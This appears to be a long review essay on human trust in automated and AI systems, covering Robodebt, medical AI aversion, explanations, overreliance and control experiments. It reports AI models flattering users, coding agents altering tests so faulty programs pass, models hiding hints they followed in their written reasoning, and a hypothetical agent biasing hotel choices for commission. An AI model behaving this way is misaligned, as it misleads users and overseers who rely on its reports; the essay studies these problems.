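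A system's bad conduct affects people's trust in it, as do its good words. *The Effect of Perceived Benevolence on Trust in Automation* (Clark, 2018) describes an experiment at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which 106 people teamed up with a program called BRIAN. They earned points in visual search tasks and then chose whether to invest them in BRIAN, which decided how to share the profits. For some participants, BRIAN lost every invested point through an error, while for others it stole all the points they had invested.

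Clark (2018), in *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming*, reported that participants trusted the program significantly less on average after a theft than after an error, although they lost their investment in both cases. The difference in behaviour was larger among people who had invested more. Participants' stated trust also matched how much they invested better than it matched how often they relied on the program.

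Participants may have imagined the program as a thief, but a person who saw it only as software would have reason to respond the same way. An error may not recur, and a programmer will try to fix it, but a program with a rule for keeping other people's points will continue to keep them, and will take more of them if it works better.

### The fear of being treated as average

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use a health service when a machine provided it, and would pay less for it. They proposed that the reason was "uniqueness neglect", the concern that AI is less able than a human to account for a person's particular characteristics and circumstances.

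Several of the experiments tested this explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were choosing for somebody else, and when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision. Longoni and colleagues take these results to suggest that people worry about how the system will treat them personally, since the same people will accept it for an average patient.

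Uniqueness neglect lies somewhere between competence and benevolence. A patient might doubt that the machine can detect what is special about her, which is a worry about its competence. She might also feel that nobody is paying attention to her, and attention to a particular person is close to what Mayer and colleagues meant by benevolence. The experiments don't separate these two worries very well.

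A much better record can outweigh this resistance. Three of the experiments asked people to choose between a human provider and an alternative on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the alternative. When the alternative was an AI system with a much better record, the average rating was 5.97 for skin cancer screening, 5.54 for emergency triage and 5.48 for implanting a pacemaker. People therefore preferred the AI system, though less strongly than they preferred a human with the same advantage. In a reply to critics, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) described the resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others, and the ratings support that interpretation.

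### Robodebt

The Australian government scheme that became known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, treated several hundred thousand people as if they earned the same amount every fortnight. It compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while receiving benefits. Where the figures differed, the benefits agency asked the person to explain, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If they didn't respond or couldn't produce the payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. The government stopped relying on this method in November 2019.

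But entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December, then gets no shifts and claims benefits from January to June. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| | Income per fortnight, January to June | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
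|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$650 |

She declared everything correctly and received the A$6,500 she was due, but averaging her income produces a debt of A$5,850. The same calculation would have been correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the method worked for people with steady incomes but not for those whose hours varied.

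So far this is a failure of competence, but the way officials responded to the problem makes it a matter of benevolence as well. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, describes how lawyers in the social services department warned before the scheme began that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers nevertheless took a proposal to Cabinet which indicated that no new legislation was necessary. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts based on averaging, but the government neither challenged those decisions in court nor stopped using the method. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts.

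The government had expected the scheme to save more than a billion dollars. An agency whose main aim was to pay people correctly would have treated the tribunal decisions as evidence of a fault, but this agency had already promised the savings, so admitting the fault was expensive. The scheme also required claimants to disprove their debts, so the government gained revenue from any error that a claimant lacked the time or payslips to contest.

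When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. By then, the government had agreed to refund the money and cancel the outstanding debts. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. Evidence from the Royal Commission later led the claimants to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

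Robodebt is a hard case for the narrower readings of benevolence. The software contained no malice, and it recovered money roughly as its designers intended, so it served its purpose on Lee and See's definition. Whether claimants thought it benevolent made very little difference, because they had not chosen to rely on it and could not stop.

A benevolent system can still decide against a claimant. Some people receive more than the law allows, and recovering the excess serves taxpayers and other claimants. Benevolence towards a decision subject requires only that the people who run the system care whether the debt is real and don't profit from her difficulty in disproving it.

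Degli-Esposti and Arroyo make the related point that transparency gives highly vulnerable and dependent people, such as citizens dealing with the police, little control over what the authority does. A fuller explanation of income averaging would have helped some Australians to object, but it would not have changed the scheme's purpose. Designers therefore need mechanisms that ensure the authority's competence, integrity and benevolence. Rights of appeal are one such mechanism, though they help only those who use them.

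### Flattery and cheating by AI models

By reading memos and budget papers, an investigator could learn a good deal about whom Robodebt served. This works less well for language models, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules their developers wrote, and training can produce behaviour that nobody intended.

In part of that training, raters typically compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. People usually prefer answers that are good for them, but they also like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, for example by giving up correct answers when a user questioned them. In the preference data it examined, agreement with the user's views was one of the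 best predictors of which answer people chose.

Users can easily mistake flattery for goodwill. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, flattering answers about a personal conflict left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. They thus attributed more benevolence to the model when its advice was worse for them.

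OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead its users, but they could not have reliably predicted the model's behaviour from the company's intentions. GPT-4o is now old, and current models may flatter less, but a developer that trains on users' approval, or competes for it, still benefits when its model agrees with them.

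Making a system more capable does not by itself make it benevolent. Ability determines how well a system achieves its goals, not what those goals are. Suppose a user tells an agent to make a faulty program pass its tests. The agent could repair the program or alter the tests. If its training checked only whether the tests passed, both methods earned the same reward, and a more capable agent will be better at both.

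Coding agents do sometimes tamper with tests in this way. This is arguably a failure of integrity, which the four dimensions leave out, but it also harms the user, who ends up with a program that doesn't work and a report that it does. Cheating is useful evidence because it concerns what an agent does, so nobody has to decide whether the agent wanted to deceive. But it covers only part of benevolence. The hotel agent could book the 120-euro room every night without cheating, if its instructions were to prefer the higher commission.

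## Does understanding a system make people trust it more wisely?

In most experiments, explanations make people accept a system's output more often, whether or not it is right. They improve judgement mainly when they make errors quick to find. Many people want understandable systems because they expect that someone who knows how a system works will know when to trust it. The traveller, for example, might catch the hotel agent favouring its developer if she could see how it ranks hotels. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an old warning by Knee and Schryver that operators may rely blindly on an intelligent machine that performs consistently at tasks they don't fully understand.

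### Seeing, predicting and knowing why

A person can see what a system is doing, predict what it will do next, or know why it made a decision, and can do any one of these without the others. Someone watching a lift's floor display sees what the lift is doing but may not know where it will stop next. After a few years with a spam filter, people can often predict which newsletters it will block but not explain why. A rejected loan applicant may know the reason from a letter but not whether the system would reject her again next year.

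The official in the welfare office mostly needs to see which payments the system has stopped this morning and predict which it will stop next week, because otherwise she will act too late. (In some aircraft accidents, the crew did not know that the function working against them existed.) Knowing why the system stopped a particular payment helps her only if it helps her decide whether to restore it.

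The overseer needs to predict which kinds of cases the system will get wrong, and knowing why it fails helps him do this. If it stops payments to hourly workers because their tax records arrive weeks late, he can expect the same trouble with seasonal workers. The mother wants to dispute the decision, so the reason for it matters most to her, and some laws give people a right to an explanation. A live view of the system's activity would be useless to her. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) similarly noted in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that a regulator asking why one person was denied a loan may need something different from a data scientist debugging the model.

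### The railway signallers

The best field evidence that understanding matters comes from British railways. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied signallers who work with a program called Automated Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers can switch ARS off, but they usually leave it running and set a particular route themselves before it does. ARS doesn't indicate which route it will set next, so they have to predict this from experience.

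A researcher observed 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of ARS, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes, and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. Each signaller also rated 19 statements, such as "I understand how ARS works". Signallers at the same workstation, at the same time of day and with nearly identical traffic, behaved very differently. Across all sessions, they spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening.

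Balfe and colleagues then compared the eight signallers who intervened least with the five who intervened most. The first group reported trusting ARS more and understanding it better. The groups differed on two of the three statements about understanding, on one statement each about feedback, predictability and reliability, and on one about faith that ARS would cope with unfamiliar situations, but on none of the three about competence. Balfe and colleagues suggested that understanding and feedback may matter more than competence for real safety-critical systems.

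That conclusion is probably too strong. The signallers all agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions but strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. An opinion that everyone shares can't explain why some people intervene more than others, but it may still determine how much the group as a whole trusts the system.

Signallers also rated how well they thought they understood ARS. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it doesn't show which route it will set. Some of them may just have been expressing a good opinion of ARS. The study compared 19 statements across three kinds of behaviour (monitoring, intervening and time off task), which makes 57 tests, and about three of those would be significant by chance. It found nine significant differences, so the overall pattern is probably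 real, but any one of them might not be.

Nobody checked whether the interventions were right, so the study links understanding to trust but can't show whether the trust was deserved. Of the three statements about understanding, signallers agreed least with the one about why ARS makes its decisions, so experienced operators can evidently work with a system for years without knowing much about why it acts as it does.

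### Transparent models and missed errors

Researchers can judge whether trust is deserved when they know the right answers. In four experiments with 3,800 online participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment. The two-fact version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

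In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were much better at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Following the model more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The participants also saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Neither version of the formula accounts for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who could see the formula were in the best position to notice this, but they corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't see it. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. A rough conversion of the test statistics suggests that seeing the two-fact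 formula improved people's predictions of the model's output by about 0.9 standard deviations, while seeing a formula made them worse at correcting this error by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The harm is fairly small, but most people would have expected a benefit.

This probably happened because the formula drew attention away from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people correct the price more, and those who saw the formula then did about as well as those who didn't. An official might similarly study a list of the factors behind a stopped payment and never open the payslips. She would probably be better off with a note that this claimant is paid by the hour and the tax record is five weeks old.

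The researchers themselves used the formula to work out which apartments the model would get badly wrong. Their job was like an overseer's, because they had time to examine the model and were looking for a type of failure rather than pricing one apartment.

### Explanations of wrong answers

Several earlier studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the gap is that large, even a bad explanation will improve people's accuracy if it makes them agree with the AI more often.

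Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people to decide whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who worked with it saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

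On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

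Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggested this was because most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

Few people used the explanations to check the AI. When the researchers coded a sample of participants' accounts of how they had worked, only about 5% described doing so. The share was 2% for the logic questions, where checking took the most effort.

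### When explanations help

Making people think before they accept an answer helps somewhat. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the most important ingredient. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

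When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice from the start followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time. Designs that prompted people to think lowered the first figure to 48% and raised the second to 27%. People without any AI still did better, choosing the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals.

Across all the meals, however, participants found the right ingredient only slightly more often with the other designs (57%) than when they saw the advice immediately (56%). The AI was right in three-quarters of cases, so these averages imply that the extra thinking lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People became more sceptical, but only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they trusted and liked least, so a designer who relied on satisfaction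 surveys would probably choose the wrong version.

Better explanations can do more to help people trust a system wisely. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people. Most of the studies tested how often participants accepted an AI's wrong answers. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

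On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On large mazes, which were hard to solve from scratch, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Writing the path out as a list of moves ("left, up, right") gave the same information but didn't help, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, people never accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

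### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. In a simplified form, a person checks when

chance that the system is wrong × value of catching the error > cost of checking

Suppose that one stopped payment in 20 is a mistake, and that each mistake the official misses later leads to two hours of work for her on an appeal. Checking a case then saves her an average of six minutes of appeal work (120 ÷ 20), so it isn't worthwhile if she has to spend 30 minutes with the file. It becomes worthwhile if the system shows the two conflicting figures side by side, with the dates they cover, because she can then check in two minutes.

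An explanation can also discourage checking by making the system seem more reliable. If the official comes to believe that only one stop in 100 is a mistake, she will expect a check to save her just 1.2 minutes, so even the two-minute check will no longer seem worthwhile. This would explain why similar explanations help in one study and do harm in another, depending on whether they reduce the time needed for checking more than they reduce doubt.

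The calculation also leaves out the family's rent. The official may be sensible to skip a check that saves her little time, but the family is harmed most by the error. The effect of the 50-cent bonus suggests that people check more when they lose something by making errors, so an agency could increase checking by making it easier or by giving officials a reason to care about mistakes.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argued more strongly that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by this test. In the five cases where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not, and in the remaining three they did equally well without the explanation. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided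 which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Both had also worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, so they already had a view on the question.

Many decisions can't be verified. An official can check two income figures against a payslip, but if a system predicts that a claimant will commit fraud next year and lists her age and address as the main factors, no document in the file can show that the prediction is wrong. A faulty explanation doesn't prove that the answer is wrong either. For example, a system can suggest a correct exit from a maze even when the path it highlights crosses a wall.

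### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give easy-to-read reasons with their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether these reasons help people judge the answers. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

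| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own answer correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. The explanations were not worthless, since they raised agreement with right answers more, but sources did more for overall accuracy. (People agreed so often with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

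This fits the cost-of-checking account, because a link makes an answer easier to check, whereas a fluent paragraph mainly makes it sound better. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

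Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of the other wrong answers with explanations. The contradictions appeared only in certain questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. The answers date from mid-2024, and newer models probably contradict themselves less often. That makes them more accurate, but it also removes one of the easiest ways to notice that an answer is wrong.

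Later work broadly supports the distinction between checking and persuasion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, separates cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it seem more authoritative. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not make people accept more wrong answers. Participants could also consult evidence, which they often used to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Those who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less used the evidence more.

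Easier checking doesn't guarantee better judgement, though. The same review describes an experiment on three ways of reducing overreliance on language models. All three reduced it in at least some versions, but they generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model, and some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

Many models also display a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working they write before answering, or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found high rates of false trust when people saw traces or summaries, which can make wrong answers harder to detect. It suggested that people trust them because they look like a human expert's working. Like the written directions for the maze, a long trace includes every step but takes nearly as much effort to follow as the problem takes to solve. The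 same is true of an AI agent's log of several hundred actions. An agent that has booked a trip could instead show each payment next to its receipt, which the user could check in a minute.

These explanations may also not reflect how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues noted that a language model's explanation typically gives reasons why the answer is correct, which need not be what led the model to it. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) did this with 11 models. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) With simple hints, all 11 sometimes followed the hint without mentioning it, although some did so at more than ten times the rate of others. When using the hint required some calculation, models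 rarely left it unmentioned, with one clear exception. Written reasoning therefore seems more dependable when the model needs to write down its working to get the answer.

Fok and Weld consider this kind of faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. If a model proves a theorem, a reader can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. But they accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or predict how it will behave in new cases, which an overseer needs to do. An overseer who reads 500 plausible reasons for stopping payments will learn little about the system's errors if those reasons didn't produce the decisions.

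Unfaithful explanations can also mislead users, even when every statement in them is true. Suppose the hotel agent picks the 120-euro hotel for its commission and tells the traveller that the hotel is closer to the station. She can confirm this on a map in a few seconds, and she will probably trust the agent more afterwards. To discover the bias, she would need to see the hotels the agent passed over and what each one pays the developer.

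## Does being able to intervene make people trust a system more?

In most experiments on this question, people trust a system more, or use it more often, when they have some way to intervene. How much they can change by intervening seems to matter less. A traveller may trust a hotel-booking agent more because she can cancel any booking it makes, even if she rarely checks her bookings before the cancellation deadline.

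Directability is the ability to intervene in a system, such as by pausing it, changing its instructions, undoing what it did or replacing its decision. The person also has to notice the problem in time, and the system has to respond. A cancel button that takes effect too late gives her no directability, though she may well feel she has some.

### Does control replace trust or support it?

Mayer and colleagues define trust as holding "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the other party. Directability is that ability, so listing it as a reason for trust is puzzling.

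One answer is that control replaces trust. For example, employees can cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a manager would punish any deceit. Mayer and colleagues expected trust to become more important as companies moved to self-directed teams, whose managers can't easily watch what employees do. On this view, a manager with plenty of either trust or supervision needs less of the other.

Controls can also hide how the other party would behave without them. Mayer and colleagues noted that someone may behave predictably well only because of strong controls, and that others may be unwilling to be vulnerable to that person without those controls. If a bank blocks every payment above 500 euros, an owner who has seen an agent handle small payments well still knows little about how it would handle one of 5,000.

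The other answer is that control makes it reasonable to trust a system partially at first. Jiang, Verhagen and colleagues, in *Directability's influence on human-agent trust*, cite earlier researchers for the view that being able to direct an agent lets a person begin to trust it partially. A manager might read a new employee's first 20 letters before they go out, then one in five, and eventually none. Reading the letters protects her at the start and gives her the evidence that later lets her stop.

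These answers are compatible. Trust "irrespective of" control can exist with or without control, so the definition leaves open whether control helps to produce trust. In Mayer and colleagues' model, control could lower the risk a person sees in a situation, so that she relies on the system without trusting it more. It could also let her try the system safely, and good results would then raise her opinion of it.

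If control only lowers the risk of using a system, people should use it more without thinking any better of it, and stop when they lose the control. If control supports trust, their opinion of the system should improve too. Researchers can't distinguish between these effects if they record only how often people use the system.

### When control should change the decision

A simple decision rule helps to show what control is worth. The rule and its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a shop owner is deciding whether to let an AI agent pay a supplier. The agent saves her time worth 15 euros (G), but there is a 2% chance (p) that it pays the wrong account, which would cost her 1,000 euros (L). Without any control, she should rely on the agent if

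G > pL

The expected loss is 20 euros, so she should make the payment herself.

Now suppose she can watch the agent and cancel a wrong payment. She manages this in time with probability d. When she does, she still loses 100 euros (L′) in fees and delays, and watching costs her attention worth 1 euro (c) for every payment, right or wrong. She should rely on the agent if

G > p[(1 − d)L + dL′] + c

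| Her control | Chance of cancelling in time (d) | Expected cost in euros | Worth it for a gain of 15 euros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 | No |
| Usually works | 0.6 | 10.20 | Yes |
| Rarely works | 0.1 | 19.20 | No |

Someone who believes she catches 60% of wrong payments, but really catches 10%, expects to gain 4.80 euros from each payment and instead loses 4.20 on average. With these numbers, control is worth having only if she catches more than a third of the wrong payments.

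Control also changes whether the owner should rely on the agent only when it gets between 1.5% and about 3% of payments wrong. Below that range, she should rely on it even with no control. Above it, a 60% chance of cancelling a wrong payment isn't enough to make relying on it worthwhile. If nobody can undo a payment once the agent has made it, L′ is as large as L, and watching afterwards just costs her another euro.

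The rule treats d as fixed, but in practice it depends on how closely the owner watches. The operators in Muir and Moray's study monitored the milk plant's automation less as they came to trust it. If the cancel button reassures the owner so much that she stops watching, she saves a euro on each payment, but d falls towards zero and her expected cost rises back to about 20 euros.

The rule, like the calculation of when an official should check a file, leaves out what other people could lose. The cancel button also doesn't change p. If an owner decides that her agent makes fewer mistakes because she can cancel its payments, she is confusing her own safety with the agent's competence, unless she has learned something about the agent by using the button.

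### Slight changes to a forecast

The best-known experiments on control come from Dietvorst and colleagues, who tested whether giving people a little control would overcome the aversion to imperfect algorithms that they had found in 2015. In the first of three studies, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to predict how the students had scored on a maths test. They could get help from a statistical model, and all learned that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned $5 if their average error was at most five percentiles, and $1 less for each further five. Copying a model with that average error would have earned them $2.

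One group had to either use the model's predictions unchanged or ignore them. Another could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of the 20 predictions with any number they liked. A final group saw every prediction and could use it as much or as little as they wanted.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were considerably more likely to choose a model when they could modify its predictions, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In the second study, how much they could change the predictions had surprisingly little effect on their choice. The researchers concluded that people want some control over the outcome, rather than more control.

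This is hard to explain if people value control because it lets them prevent errors. When the model is wrong by 40 percentiles, someone who can move its prediction by 10 still ends up wrong by at least 30. A wider limit should therefore be more attractive, at least to people who believe their changes will help. Many are probably wrong to believe this, since Dietvorst and colleagues noted earlier research showing that people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them. The improvement in accuracy came from getting people to use the model at all, and a tight limit was useful because it stopped them from doing much damage. In the third study, people whose changes were limited performed better in the long run than people who could change as much as they liked, and were about equally satisfied.

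The third study also gives some evidence that control supports trust rather than merely replacing it. Participants who could modify the model were more likely to believe that it made better forecasts, and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts. A smaller risk of loss can explain why people use a model, but it doesn't explain why they think the model is more accurate.

The same model made the predictions for everyone, so differences in model quality can't explain that belief. In their 2015 experiments, people who had watched both a model and human forecasters overestimated the model's error, so a better opinion of the model may have been closer to the truth. But nothing in the third study suggests that control would improve people's opinions only of good models. A seller with a poor model might get the same benefit by adding a slider that moves its predictions by a few points.

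The preference also applies to human forecasts. In a supplementary study, people preferred the forecasts of a previous participant, who was not an expert, when they could modify them. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that people want to be able to correct any source they expect to make mistakes.

Participants in these experiments could think for as long as they liked about each student, and they always knew when it was time to intervene. Directability also requires speed, and a person who is comfortable adjusting forecasts might be much less confident about stopping a payment in time.

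### Having a say in how the algorithm works

People can also have control over a system before it makes any predictions. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes outcome control, the ability to appeal against or modify an algorithm's predictions, from process control, which is control over how the algorithm is developed. A bank clerk who can change a credit score has outcome control, and she would also have process control if she had helped choose what the score takes into account.

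Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared process control and outcome control with online participants. Letting people choose the model's training algorithm reduced their aversion to the model, but letting them change its input factors did not. Giving them both process and outcome control worked no better than giving them either one alone.

This pattern would be strange if people valued control for the errors it could prevent. Someone who selects a training algorithm still can't correct a wrong prediction, and few members of the public would know which algorithm suits the task. The factors seem easier to judge, since most people have some idea of whether a student's previous grades predict a test score. The pattern also doesn't fit the idea that any involvement is enough, because changing the factors is a form of involvement too.

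The experiment also repeated the earlier test of outcome control. Cheng and Chouldechova say their results only partly confirm the earlier findings and raise problems of reproducibility. Some control therefore probably makes people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm, but the size of the effect is less certain than it seemed from the original studies.

### Commands, suggestions and warnings

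People can control an agent that acts in the world in more ways than they can control a forecast. In a student project at Delft University of Technology, Jiang and colleagues had 12 people play a computer game in which the player and an agent searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and carried them to a drop zone in the right order. A tiger, which usually stayed in one of the rooms, could eat the player but couldn't hurt the agent, and a fire could destroy either.

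Each person played four rounds in a varying order. In one round they could not send the agent any messages. Each of the other three allowed only one kind of message: commands to go to a room, which the agent always obeyed; suggestions, which it sometimes followed; or warnings to stay away from a room, which it almost always respected. After every round, players answered eight questions about their trust in the agent. Jiang and colleagues also counted how often players went into the tiger's room themselves, and took this as a sign that players did not trust the agent to go instead.

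| What the player could send | Average trust out of 5 | Visits to the tiger's room per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Warnings | 2.69 | 1.00 |
| Suggestions | 2.94 | 0.67 |
| Commands | 3.10 | 0.75 |

Trust was significantly higher with commands or suggestions than with no messages. The differences between commands, suggestions and warnings were not significant, though with 12 players only a very large difference would have reached significance. Visits to the tiger's room showed the same pattern, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

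Those visits are a doubtful measure of trust. A player who can't send messages can't direct the agent to the tiger's room, so she may go there herself even if she trusts the agent. The number of visits also matched the questionnaires poorly. Within the rounds without messages, for example, players who reported more trust tended to visit the tiger more often, the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues expected.

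A more serious problem is that control may have helped players win. On average, they rated their trust 1.09 points higher in rounds they won, nearly as large as the 1.15-point gap between commands and no messages. Players who could tell the agent where to go may have trusted it more because the team collected the blocks faster. That would still be an effect of directability, but it would work through performance and disappear in a game where commands didn't affect the result.

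Suggestions did about as well as commands, even though the agent could ignore them. This resembles the forecasting result, in which small adjustments appealed to people about as much as large ones. Ratings varied more with commands and warnings. Jiang and colleagues guessed that players may abruptly lose trust in an agent that seems to disobey a definite order, whereas players who only made a suggestion were prepared for the agent to do something else. An obedient agent could easily have looked disobedient in this game, because it read messages only when choosing its next room and some players' internet connections added a delay of about three seconds.

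### An undo button for an AI agent

To test whether control affects trust independently of performance, researchers need to vary the controls while keeping the system's behaviour the same. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Task-State Governance* with AI agents that operate ordinary apps by clicking and typing. Their interface, TaskVM, shows the user what the agent is supposed to change, what it must leave alone and what the apps currently display. A user moving a meeting by a day, for instance, can mark a flight booking as something the agent must not touch. She can also pause the agent, edit its goal, save a checkpoint and roll the task back.

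TaskVM sorts actions by how reversible they are. The agent can clear a box it ticked in an unsent form. It can't take back a sent message, but it can send a second one cancelling the first. A completed payment is final, and the interface marks it as irreversible instead of offering an undo button that won't work. In the decision rule, L′ is close to zero for the ticked box, equal to L for the payment and somewhere in between for the message.

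In the main user study, 37 people used and rated both TaskVM and a more familiar interface in which they watched the agent's screen and typed instructions into a chat. The agent's actions were prerecorded, so it took the same steps and made the same errors at the same moments with either interface.

Average trust was 4.36 out of 7 with the chat and 5.54 with TaskVM. People's sense that they could influence, stop and correct the agent rose from 4.63 to 5.56, and the largest increase was in how able they felt to stop and redirect it. Eleven people rolled back tasks a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two people did so a total of four times with the chat. Most of the TaskVM rollbacks came in tasks where people hadn't been asked to roll anything back.

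Since the agent behaved identically, these differences can't come from better performance, as they could in the block game, where this is the main weakness. But TaskVM also shows people more about what the agent has done, so the study doesn't separate the effect of directability from that of understandability. When the researchers asked what had changed in the apps and what the agent was now aiming for, participants were about 70% confident with either interface, but their answers were fully correct in 12 of 21 cases with TaskVM and 9 of 20 with the chat. The samples are too small to establish that TaskVM improved understanding, but better understanding could account for part of the extra trust.

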